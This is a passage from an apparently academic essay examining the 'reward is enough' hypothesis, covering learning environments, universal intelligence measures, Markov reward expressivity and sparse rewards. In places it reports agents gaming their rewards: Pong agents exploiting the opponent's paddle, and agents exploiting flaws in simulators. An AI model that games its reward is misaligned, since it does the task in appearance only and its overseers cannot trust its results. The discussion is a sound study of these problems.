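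That objection is weak, because Silver and colleagues treat the squirrel's brain as the decision-maker, and the brain is physically distinct from the paw. Alexander raises a better one by asking whether the punishment for touching a hot stove happens when the finger touches it, when the signal reaches the brain, or when the brain has interpreted the signal. If it happens once the brain has interpreted the signal, part of the brain has to count as environment. A computer program that receives its reward through a defined input doesn't raise this problem, so the definition fits machines better than animals.

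Alexander compares the claim that the human world is a reinforcement learning environment to Newtonian physics, an excellent approximation that is not literally true. He thinks the learning conjecture would follow trivially if the human world were literally such an environment and people were agents in it. That seems too generous, since a learning algorithm could still be too slow. But he is right that an approximation can work for perception and chess and still fail for an ability nobody has checked.

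### Children in different cultures

Silver and colleagues consider which environment an agent needs. They argue that the particular friends, enemies, teachers, toys, tools and libraries it meets will shape which abilities it develops, but that some form of intelligence will emerge whatever those particulars are. Different environments might produce powerful intelligences that can't be ranked against each other. As support, they point to children, whose brains develop differently depending on their experience but who acquire sophisticated abilities whatever their culture or education.

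The observation about children is broadly right. Children in very different societies learn to talk, find their way around and work out what other people want. How much these abilities vary is less certain, because researchers have mostly studied children from rich Western families, who may be at one extreme for the species. The question is how much of the environment differs between these societies.

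A child in Lagos and a child in Oslo grow up in similar environments by the article's definition, which includes the body. They have the same kind of hands and eyes, and both get hungry. Adults who talk all day feed them and keep them away from fires. Their brains also share an evolutionary past, which isn't part of the environment but determines what each of them starts with. The comparison changes only the language, customs, schooling and weather, so it can't show that general intelligence would emerge in any environment.

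A fair test would change something that all these children share, such as company, but nobody can ethically raise a child without it. The few children known to have grown up almost without company had severe trouble learning language, though most were also neglected in other ways. Researchers can run the test on machines instead, by giving the same learner different bodies, senses and companions and measuring what it can do afterwards.

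Some environments, even complicated ones, also require no abilities from an agent. Legg and Hutter describe a world where the agent's actions and observations are related in complicated ways, but the reward is always at its maximum. The agent would find this world very hard to predict, but every policy is optimal, including doing nothing, because the reward is constant. A complex environment therefore produces abilities only if the complexity affects the reward. Silver and colleagues' answer needs this condition, so somebody has to find or build an environment that meets it.

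### An environment that rewards designing agents

Alexander's main argument concerns the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, which he calls "RL-solving intelligence". He reads the article as arguing by induction that because reward is enough for knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation, it is enough for everything within reach of human intelligence. RL-solving intelligence isn't on that list, but researchers evidently need it, and a machine with general intelligence should have whatever abilities people have. This raises the question of whether there is an environment that rewards agents for designing agents.

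Alexander also asks whether people can design good enough agents. If they can't, reinforcement learning is not a practical route to general intelligence, at least for humans. If people can but reinforcement learning agents can't learn to, reward is not enough for at least one kind of intelligence. If both can, he would count that as strong evidence for the learning conjecture.

He thinks supporters can't prove the claim by showing that agents can learn one ability after another. Suppose they show that an agent can learn chess. People can design agents that learn chess, so an agent should be able to design them too. If one does, an agent should also be able to design that agent, and so on without end.

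His proposed way out is an environment he calls $M_f$, where $f$ is a function that takes an agent and returns a number saying how good it is. $M_f$ repeats these steps:

1. It picks a number $k$ and asks the agent, now called the parent, for a new agent in exactly $k$ keystrokes.
2. The parent types the program for a child agent, along with a mathematical proof that the program really is an agent.
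3. If the answer is valid, the parent's reward is $f(\text{child})$. If not, the reward is −1.

Fixing the number of keystrokes per child stops the parent from producing many easy children. Suppose a child worth 1 takes 10 keystrokes, and any better child takes at least 100 and is worth at most 2. If the parent could choose how many keystrokes to use, it could type the easy child ten times and earn 10 in the time it would take to earn at most 2 from a better child. If the environment requires 981 keystrokes for every child, the parent saves no time by typing the easy one.

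The proof is needed because some programs never finish. If the parent submitted one that looped forever, $f$ might never finish testing it, and no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it will always respond.

Alexander imagines the parent typing nonsense for a very long time until, by luck, it submits its first valid child, an agent that always takes action 0. The parent receives a reward of 0.000000000013 and could gradually improve from there.

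If the only valid answer were one sequence of 20 keystrokes on a keyboard with 30 keys, random typing would find it about once in $30^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{29}$ attempts. Every failure brings the same reward of −1, so the parent would not learn which failures came close. $M_f$ may therefore reward the right ability even if no agent starting from nothing could acquire it there. That would be a problem only for the learning conjecture.

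As a shortcut, Alexander considers rewarding an agent for typing out the code of an existing agent, letter by letter, but that would take no ingenuity, just as memorising one fixed strategy isn't learning chess. A more elegant environment would reward every agent for typing its own code. He tentatively thinks this is impossible. If an agent with code $k$ read the instruction "act differently from the agent with code $k$", and knew both that $k$ was its own code and that $k$ always produces an action, it could work out what $k$ would do and then do something else. But whatever it does is what $k$ does, so it can't know both of these things about itself. This limits self-knowledge but may not rule out the environment, because an agent might type its own code by trial and error without recognising it.

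### Does the reward have to be direct?

Alexander insists that the environment should reward the design of agents directly. Silver and colleagues don't need so strict a condition, because they claim that abilities arise as by-products of a reward for something else. The agent that collects round pebbles might design better pebble-collecting agents if that brought in more pebbles.

He anticipates this in a footnote and asks how anyone could know that the other goal requires designing agents, since a clever agent might achieve it another way. He mentions image classifiers that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, presumably because doctors had photographed the tumours beside rulers. The Demand premise has the same problem, and the *Pong* agents that watched their opponent's paddle show that it occurs in practice.

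A supporter could also point to the human world, where some people have designed reinforcement learning agents. If those people were maximising reward, at least one environment rewards designing such agents. But this assumes that people maximise reward, which is what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The example is also discouraging for the conjecture, because the human environment took thousands of years to accumulate its mathematics, universities and computers, and even there very few people design agents.

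Alexander is looking for an example of a reinforcement learning process that produced human intelligence, and he doesn't think evolution is one. Natural selection doesn't give an animal a reward for what it does, and he doubts that a single number could measure how fit an animal is. Suppose a mutation makes animals more fertile but less able to stand heat. The first mutant's descendants might flourish for many generations and then all die in one heat wave. It also isn't obvious whether having 20 weak children is better than having three strong ones. This is a problem for Singh and colleagues' equation, in which evolution selects rewards by their effect on fitness $F$, although they needed $F$ only as a score for experiments and could define it as they liked.

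Alexander does not conclude that the article is wrong, but he argues in his 2021 workshop paper that people should establish that reinforcement learning leads to RL-solving intelligence before they conclude that it leads to general intelligence. He adds that establishing this isn't trivial. In another version, he takes no position on whether machines will master designing RL agents, but suggests that sceptics claim "computers will never master designing RL agents", which he considers easier to defend than their old predictions about chess and Go. He also complains that Silver and colleagues never say how to measure a "sufficiently powerful" agent. Without such a measure, nobody can write down $f$ or fully specify $M_f$.

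### A learning rule found by machine

Four years later, the position Alexander offered to sceptics was already harder to defend. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a machine to find the rule by which agents learn. Silver and Singh were co-authors.

A learning rule tells an agent how to change after each experience. Researchers have usually written these rules by hand, for instance by specifying how to update a value function when an outcome beats expectations. Oh and colleagues use a second neural network, a meta-network, instead. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the meta-network outputs targets for the agent's policy and internal predictions, and the agent adjusts itself towards them. An outer procedure adjusts the meta-network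 so that agents trained by it collect more reward.

The researchers developed a version called Disco57 on Atari games, where it scored 13.86, more than any earlier hand-designed rule. The figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where human performance is 1. The rule also worked on sets of games that were not used to discover it, including ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically, and Crafter, a survival game.

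This resembles $M_f$, with the reward that agents earn in the games as $f$. But an optimisation procedure that people wrote did the searching, rather than a parent agent in an environment working out how to design a child, and that difference matters for Alexander's question. People also chose the games, kept the games' scores as rewards, designed the networks and decided that a learning rule should take the form of targets for policies and predictions, leaving the procedure to find a rule of that form.

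The result gives the learning conjecture limited support. Engineers had always designed the learning rule, but much of it can now be learned from experience. This makes the choice of environments more important, because how general a rule is depends on the games it was learned from. The rule's success on unfamiliar games is evidence that it isn't suited only to Atari, but ProcGen and Crafter are video games too. Oh and colleagues cautiously conclude that the design of such algorithms "may, in the future, be led by automated methods".

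### Averaging over every environment

If nobody can justify choosing one environment, one option is to use them all. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, weighting each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Because simpler environments get more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly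 complex environment among many and Deep Blue can't cope with even trivial ones.

Under this weighting, a finite list of relatively simple environments determines almost all of an agent's score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so beyond some program length the remaining environments can change the score by less than 0.01 in total, and only finitely many programs are shorter than that. An environment that takes 1,000 bits more to describe than another gets $2^{-1000}$ times the other's weight. A forest full of animals presumably takes a very long program to describe, so the measure gives almost no weight to the kind of environment on which Silver and colleagues base their argument.

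The measure also implicitly depends on a choice of language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms a reference machine, because that choice affects the length of a program. They note that switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, because one machine can run a translator for the other, and that the constant is small for reasonable machines. But the formula uses $K$ as an exponent, so a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

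Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure, examined this problem with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of machine brings the policy's score as close as one likes to the maximum.

A simple version of their construction shows why. Imagine an environment $\nu$ that pays the maximum reward for as long as the agent does nothing, and pays zero for ever once it does anything. Give $\nu$ 99% of the weight and share the other 1% among all environments in their old proportions:

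$$\xi' = 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the original weighted mixture and $\xi'$ is the new one. Leike and Hutter prove that a mixture like this is still a valid universal weighting, because every environment keeps some weight. Under $\xi'$, an agent that does nothing scores at least 0.99 out of 1, while an agent that acts on the first step scores at most 0.01, however good it is at everything else.

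If Alexander used this measure as his $f$, the first valid child in his example, which always takes action 0, could be worth almost 1 instead of 0.000000000013, and the parent would then have almost nothing left to learn.

The same trick works against AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined and no computer can run exactly. AIXI has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, but on a different machine it can score close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

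Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily each can imitate the others, which failed because the stable ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem either, since somebody has to choose the standard. That requirement might not even exclude the rigged machines, because by Leike and Hutter's calculation, a machine rigged with a tolerance of 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

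Leike and Hutter's results are also relevant to the learning conjecture, because AIXI uses the same kind of weighting as its starting beliefs. They describe beliefs under which any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with those beliefs follows the policy as long as it brings a reasonable reward, so it never discovers that the beliefs are wrong. If the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, the agent will keep getting a third of them right, when it could get about half by tossing a coin. A rich environment does not help an agent whose beliefs stop it from exploring. Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can reduce the problem, though some of it may sacrifice a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

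In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness had already faced the choice of machine as a practical problem when they turned the measure into a test that a computer can run. Their program generates random environments in BF, an eight-symbol programming language to which they added a ninth symbol for randomness. It runs an agent in each environment and averages the rewards. They cut off any environment that computes for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and reversed the sign of the rewards in half the runs so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

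Legg and Veness acknowledge that no machine is standard and that another language would have given a different test. A language built around lists, for example, would favour agents that are good with lists. They hoped the choice would matter, but not enough to make the test useless. They thought the best complex machine would be one that closely resembles the real world, so that the test would become "a simulated version of reality". Somebody who set out to average over every environment to avoid choosing one would then have to decide what reality is like and write it down.

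### Simulators and the world

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the article, now disagree about where a machine should get the experience it needs to become intelligent, which is a question about the learning conjecture. Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, announced in April 2026 with $1.1 billion in funding, plans to train agents in simulations. Sutton's Oak Lab holds that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

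AlphaZero is the obvious precedent for training agents in simulation. It could play enormous numbers of games against itself because a computer can reproduce Go exactly. Simulation is also fast. An agent with one body that acts once a second takes about 32 million actions in a year, while a thousand simulated copies running at a hundred times that speed would take about three trillion. Simulation is safer too, because an agent learning to clean a simulated kitchen can't injure anyone.

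A program can capture everything that matters about Go by including its rules, but a simulated kitchen contains only what its programmers thought of. Agents playing *Pong* used the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball, which the game's programmers hadn't intended. An agent that trains for trillions of steps has many chances to find places where a simulator differs from the world, and it will exploit them whenever doing so earns more reward than learning something useful.

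Sutton's position fits his 2021 AIhub interview with Hanson, where he described people as perhaps "really complicated reward maximisers interacting with a really complicated world". The McGill slides on *Reward is enough* similarly give the natural world as an environment rich enough for reward to be enough. They allow that some simulated worlds may be too, but add that most of those in reinforcement learning research "are definitely NOT rich enough".

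Simulators can become more complex than their designers first make them. When agents train against each other, each agent's progress makes the problem harder for the others, so nobody has to write the harder problems in advance. The designers still decide what the agents can do to each other. This hardly matters in Go, but the designers of a simulated society might leave out whatever makes people need language. A good way to settle the dispute would be to move agents from a simulator into the real world and measure how much they have to relearn. Experiments in Minecraft and in computer-generated worlds are a partial step towards this test.

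As a training ground, the world is slow, and most of its complexity makes no difference to any particular reward, as in the intricate environment where every policy is optimal. A robot arm that sorts parcels in a warehouse is in the same world as a squirrel, but it may never need to know about anything except parcels. Oak Lab's researchers don't have to program the world, but anyone who trains an agent in it still has to choose the agent's body, its senses and where to put it.

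## Is a single number enough to express an agent's goals?

Whoever chooses an agent's reward has to fit everything the agent should care about into a single number. Silver and colleagues write that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes that favour or avoid risk. A goal that a single number can't express would refute Sutton's reward hypothesis, which covers every goal. It wouldn't necessarily refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which needs only some rewards to be demanding enough to produce general intelligence.

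The question still matters to both of the article's claims. If the goals of real animals can't be expressed as one number, the hypothesis is wrong about what their abilities are for. If the goals that people want to give machines can't be, the learning conjecture might still be true, but the resulting intelligent machine would not do what its builders intended.

### Food and water

*Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), accepts that maximising reward can explain intelligence but argues that the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each objective. Its first objection is that adding up objectives with fixed weights rules out some reasonable choices.

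Suppose a squirrel can spend the day in an oak wood, which offers 1 unit of food and no water, at a pond, which offers 1 unit of water and no food, or by a stream, which offers 0.4 of each. Give food a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and water the weight $1-w$. The three places then score

$$\text{wood} = w, \qquad \text{pond} = 1-w, \qquad \text{stream} = 0.4w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4$$

Since $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The stream therefore scores lower than at least one of the wood and the pond whatever the weights, although a squirrel that needs some of both might sensibly choose it.

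A single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum, though. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the wood and the pond score 0 and the stream scores 0.4. This works for one day but fails over two. A squirrel that visits the wood and then the pond ends up with 1 unit of each, more than the 0.8 of each it would get from two days at the stream, but its reward is 0 on both days. Rewarding each day's increase in whichever store is smaller fixes this. The day in the wood then earns 0, because the squirrel still has no water, and the day at the pond earns 1. The rewards now add up to the correct total, but the reward for visiting the pond depends on what the squirrel has already stored.

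Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if any Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some way of combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that order. Apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore can't rank policies by their worst objective, by how many objectives reach a threshold, or by one objective once another is high enough. In the squirrel's case, the state has to include the sizes of its stores. It usually would, because Silver and colleagues count the squirrel's body and its buried nuts as part of the environment.

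Skalse and Abate's theorem is also about averages. A squirrel that tosses a coin to choose between the wood and the pond gets 0.5 of each objective on average, so even on its worst objective it does better than it would at the stream. But after any one toss it has either no food or no water. Being unable to express a goal about averages matters less if the animal only cares about what actually happens to it.

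Lexical priorities, where one objective always comes first and another only breaks ties, are harder to express. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering. Suppose a delivery robot must never accept any extra chance of injuring someone for the sake of speed. If the penalty for an injury is a million points and a minute saved earns one point, the robot will accept an extra one-in-a-billion chance of injury to save a minute, because the expected penalty is only 0.001 points. A penalty of a trillion points would prevent that, but not an extra chance of one in a quadrillion. With any finite penalty, the robot will accept some small enough risk. It is less clear whether anyone really has such a priority, since people who put safety first still accept the risk of driving to the cinema.

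### Learning about several rewards at once

Vamplew and colleagues also think an agent with several rewards adapts faster when its goals change. Suppose food has a weight of 0.7 and water 0.3. An agent that receives only the weighted total learns that the wood is worth 0.7, the pond 0.3 and the stream 0.4. If a drought changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, it can't work out from those three numbers what each place is worth now. An agent that recorded food and water separately can work out at once that the pond is worth 0.8.

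This is a good reason for an agent to keep the two apart in memory, but it can do so with a single reward. The reward defines what the agent maximises without limiting what it may learn. In Silver and colleagues' account, the agent may predict anything it observes, and a squirrel can see whether it has found a nut or a pond. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent might build several internal rewards from one external reward, as evolution did in animals. They argue that the agent would have to change its own structure to do this, and that having engineers provide the separate rewards is more practical. That is advice about how to build a learner, so it is relevant to the learning conjecture but has little bearing on the explanation.

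They also accept much of the article's list of abilities, agreeing that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They think it is enough even for a basic language, since reward-maximising agents have developed signals that they combine in structured ways. They doubt that it can account for all of human language, because a speaker may want to persuade someone now without losing that person's trust. But lost trust makes the person harder to persuade later, so an agent with one long-term reward also has a reason to protect that trust. Speakers do make trade-offs, but this example doesn't show that they need two rewards to do so.

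Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger case about what people should build. Engineers rarely know in advance how to weigh the objectives of a self-driving car, such as travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. If the car tracks these separately, someone else can review how it weighs them and change it. In their example, a parrot flies loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect its uncertainty about this trade-off and call a person or shut down safely. They admit that human oversight might fail with a machine much cleverer than its overseers.

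### The same side in both streets

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a Markov reward can express. Singh and Precup, who had just co-written the article with Silver and Sutton, also worked on this paper. It considers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might go through. For each, it proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

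One such task is to take the same action in two different states. For example, a designer might want a robot to drive along two streets in turn, keeping either left or right, as long as it keeps to the same side on both. The reward would have to make left-left and right-right optimal, but not the two mixed policies.

Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the total reward, discounted if necessary, that the robot collects in the first street by always keeping left or right there, and let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the totals for the second street. Because the reward depends only on the street and the side, each policy is worth the sum of its two parts. If both matching policies are optimal and worth $V$, then

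$$x_L + y_L = V, \qquad x_R + y_R = V$$

Adding these and regrouping gives

$$(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L) = 2V$$

The brackets contain the values of the two mixed policies. Neither can exceed $V$, the highest value any policy can get, so both must equal $V$. Any Markov reward that makes the matching policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

Even if the two matching policies can differ in value, they can't both beat the two mixed ones, because each pair has the same total value. The same proof works for the original example from Abel and colleagues, which requires opposite actions in the two states. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which.

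To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each test, in environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every test, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that constructs a reward when one exists and reports when none does. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This complicates training a general agent when engineers don't know where people will use it.

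The robot's problem is easy to fix. The designer can include the side it used in the last street in the robot's state, and reward it for using the same side again. Or the designer can reward keeping left, which makes left-left the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. They don't think this is good enough for engineering. A learner in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

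Another option is to use more than one number. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several Markov rewards, with a minimum for each total, can pick out any set of acceptable policies of this kind, unless some acceptable policy behaves the same as an unacceptable one in every state it visits. In the two streets, the first number could be +1 for keeping right in the first street and −1 for keeping right in the second, and the second number could be the negative of the first. Both totals must be at least −1. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a start in the first street, left-left has totals of 0 and 0, and right-right has about 0.53 and −0.53, so both pass. Each mixed policy fails because one of its totals is below −4.

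Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. A squirrel might reasonably prefer a certain 5 nuts to an even chance of 11 or none, although the gamble gives 5.5 on average, because the first few nuts matter most. A single number can represent this aversion to risk, as Silver and colleagues claim, but only if the reward for each new nut depends on how many the squirrel already has. Their definition of the environment permits this, because the environment's output may depend on the whole history. The results about Markov rewards are a practical difficulty for the learning conjecture but do little to weaken the hypothesis.

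### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues proved a more general result about which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history the agent gets. A Markov reward matching those preferences exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. For each condition, the last column gives a goal that breaks it.

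| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or likes them equally | Serve justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Of any two flats, take the one that wins on more of price, size and location |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Gather as many nuts as possible with at most a 1% chance of capture |
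| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any extra chance of injury for more speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first event may shrink all preferences about what follows by the same factor, but can't reverse them | Keep to the same side in both streets |

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to characterise rational choice under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which makes it possible to calculate the value of a history one step at a time:

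$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on what follows. The robot in the two streets violates the condition because it prefers to drive on the same side in the second street as it did in the first, and no discount can turn a preference for one side into a preference for the other.

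A goal that meets the first four conditions but breaks the fifth still has a single-number reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. The first four conditions guarantee that every history has a value, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that value rises, as with the squirrel's stores. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. A goal that breaks any of the first four conditions can't have a single-number reward, however much the agent remembers.

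The nut-gathering goal shows how independence can fail. Suppose searching near the trees yields 6 nuts a day with a 1% chance of being caught by a hawk, and searching the open field yields 10 nuts with a 2% chance. A squirrel that wants as many nuts as possible, with at most a 1% chance of capture, prefers the trees. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and stays safely in its nest on tails. If it searches near the trees on heads, it averages 3 nuts a day at a 0.5% risk. If it searches the field on heads, it averages 5 nuts at a 1% risk, which is within the limit. The squirrel therefore switches its preference to the field, which violates independence.

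People's preferences seem to reverse in a similar way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites an example from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, many people would take a certain \$1 million over a 10-in-11 chance of \$5 million, but would take a 10% chance of \$5 million over an 11% chance of \$1 million. Anyone who makes both choices breaks independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of getting nothing mixed into each. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behaviour differs from their goals, and that people can pursue a rational goal badly. This is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, but it is riskier in an explanation of human abilities, because anyone can fit a single reward to any behaviour by treating every choice that conflicts with it as a mistake.

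The three also object to completeness. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and breakfast on the same scale. Being unable to compare two things isn't the same as liking them equally. Someone who likes two jobs equally will take whichever pays slightly more, while someone who can't compare them may still not know which to take. A designer who writes down a reward has to settle every such comparison, even those nobody has thought about.

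*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* doesn't reject the reward hypothesis. It says that the hypothesis doesn't really deserve the name "dogma" and helped to produce many of the field's best results, but that researchers should know what they give up when they write a reward. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses similar evidence to argue that the hypothesis is disproved, because no Markov reward can express natural tasks that involve several objectives, an aversion to risk, or a concern with what the agent could have done ("always be able to return to the start"). Part of this disagreement is about wording. The proofs refute the hypothesis if it covers every goal anyone can describe and allows only Markov rewards, but it is a theorem if it covers only goals that meet the five conditions.

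Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several languages for expressing goals. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself but contributes to an ordering of policies. They list languages that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, lexical priorities and satisficing (looking for an option that is good enough). Markov rewards, however, make it easy to calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow, and Abel and Ho say it is unknown whether satisficing has any comparable advantage. An engineer may reasonably choose a language that expresses fewer goals if agents can learn from it.

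### Do animals have one goal?

The hypothesis would be harder to defend if animals had goals that break the first four conditions. Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has many drives, including hunger, thirst, social contact and the avoidance of pain. Even salt produces several signals, which come from receptors on the tongue, sensors that respond to swallowing it, and detectors that monitor the blood. They argue that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They accept that one region of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may represent different rewards in something like a common currency, but the relative values change, with food worth more to an animal when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty.

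A single reward can represent goals whose relative value changes. Suppose a squirrel is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and its discomfort is the sum of the squares of these shortfalls, $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Let its reward be the fall in discomfort. One unit of water lowers discomfort by $9 - 4 = 5$, and one unit of food lowers it by 1, so the squirrel drinks. Once it is only 1 unit short of each, a unit of water is worth the same as a unit of food. The relative value of food and water changes with the squirrel's body, even though the formula stays the same. A single reward can also make pain urgent by subtracting a large amount at every moment the pain lasts.

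Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticise the single reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they agree that having many drives doesn't refute it. Their objection concerns the form of a drive. An animal dies if its temperature or water level gets too high or too low, so they think a drive works more like a limit to stay within than a quantity to maximise. The goal of gathering nuts without exceeding a 1% risk includes such a limit, and a single reward can't represent it.

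But it is hard to show that an animal has such a goal. Suppose a second squirrel has no limit on risk, but gets a reward of 1 per nut and loses 450 if a hawk catches it. The trees are then worth $6 - 4.5 = 1.5$ a day, the field $10 - 9 = 1$ and the nest 0, so it also searches near the trees. An experimenter could tell the two squirrels apart by removing the trees. The squirrel with the reward would go to the field every day, because the field is worth more than the nest. The squirrel with the limit would do best by going to the field on a random half of the days, which keeps its average risk at 1%. Until somebody finds animals that do this, the fact that they avoid danger doesn't show which kind of goal they have.

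Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces creatures in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank against each other. This is true, but a grasshopper never has to make that comparison between species, and the hypothesis requires only the grasshopper's own preferences to be complete.

Evidence from the brain is also inconclusive. Sutton agrees with Vamplew and colleagues that dopamine signals how much better or worse things have gone than expected, rather than the reward itself. Hamidi and Deacon cite newer work in which individual dopamine neurons carry different prediction errors for different features of a situation. They also cite simulated agents made of several competing "selves", which did better than agents with a single reward in changing environments. These results suggest that dividing up the learning is a good method,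 but a brain could make many separate predictions to serve one goal, just as a company can keep separate accounts and still aim at one profit figure.

### The world forces a choice

In his conversation with Hanson for AIhub, Sutton said he thinks that people who seem to be choosing between goals are really choosing between strategies for getting one reward. Someone may want money, a big car, a house and good relationships, but if they buy the fancy car, they can't afford the nice place to live. He said that people trade off home life and work all the time, even if they say the two are impossible to compare, and he thinks they are good at it.

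This is a reasonable answer to the objection from completeness. An animal can't be in the wood and at the pond at once, so it has to choose, and an observer can treat what it does as its preference. But a single number also requires all the choices to fit together, and being forced to choose doesn't ensure that. The flat-hunter who goes by the number of advantages always picks a flat, but might pick the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. The squirrel with a 1% limit always makes a choice too, but its choices don't fit together in the way a single number requires.

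Sutton doesn't claim to have settled this. When Hanson's lever-pressing animals led to the question of whether reward must have several dimensions, he answered "Maybe, but maybe not", and called the single number his null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is useful if people know what evidence would make them give it up, and the first four conditions supply such tests. An experimenter could offer an animal two options, then offer them again, each mixed with the same third option, and see whether its preference reverses. Occasional reversals might be mistakes, but if they persisted after long practice, with food or safety at stake, it would be hard to maintain that the animal maximises one number.

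Even if a single number can't express an agent's goals, supporters of the hypothesis could keep most of their explanation. A squirrel with separate needs for food, water and safety, and no single number that combines them, would still go hungry if it forgot where its nuts were. Its memory would serve several rewards instead of one, which is the position Vamplew and colleagues already hold.

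## Can an agent learn broad abilities from reward alone?

The learning conjecture faces a practical difficulty because an agent cannot learn from reward it never gets. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except on rare successes.

Suppose a robot stands at a door with a keypad of 10 keys. The door opens after one exact sequence of 12 presses, which brings a reward of 1, and anything else brings 0. If the robot presses keys at random, each attempt succeeds with probability

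$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{12} = 10^{-12}$$

If a robot presses buttons at random on a ten-button keypad and is rewarded only for entering the correct 12-press code, it needs a trillion attempts, on average, to get its first reward. At one press a second, that takes about 380,000 years. A thousand simulated robots running a hundred times as fast would need almost four years, or more than 600 million years if the code had 20 presses. Remembering which codes have failed only halves these times.

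Most tasks are easier than this because many different sequences succeed. If a billion of the trillion codes opened the door, a random attempt would work one time in a thousand. A squirrel can reach a nut by many slightly different routes. Inventing iron smelting is more like the keypad, because many steps have to go right before any of them brings a reward.

### Learning from more than reward

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward, including its value function, a learned model and the behaviour of other agents.

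A value function helps by passing reward back to earlier steps. Let $s_k$ be the robot's situation after $k$ correct presses, and let $V(s_k)$ be the reward it expects from there. All these values start at 0. The robot updates them with the same equation we used for the mouse that found the cheese, $\delta = r + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$.

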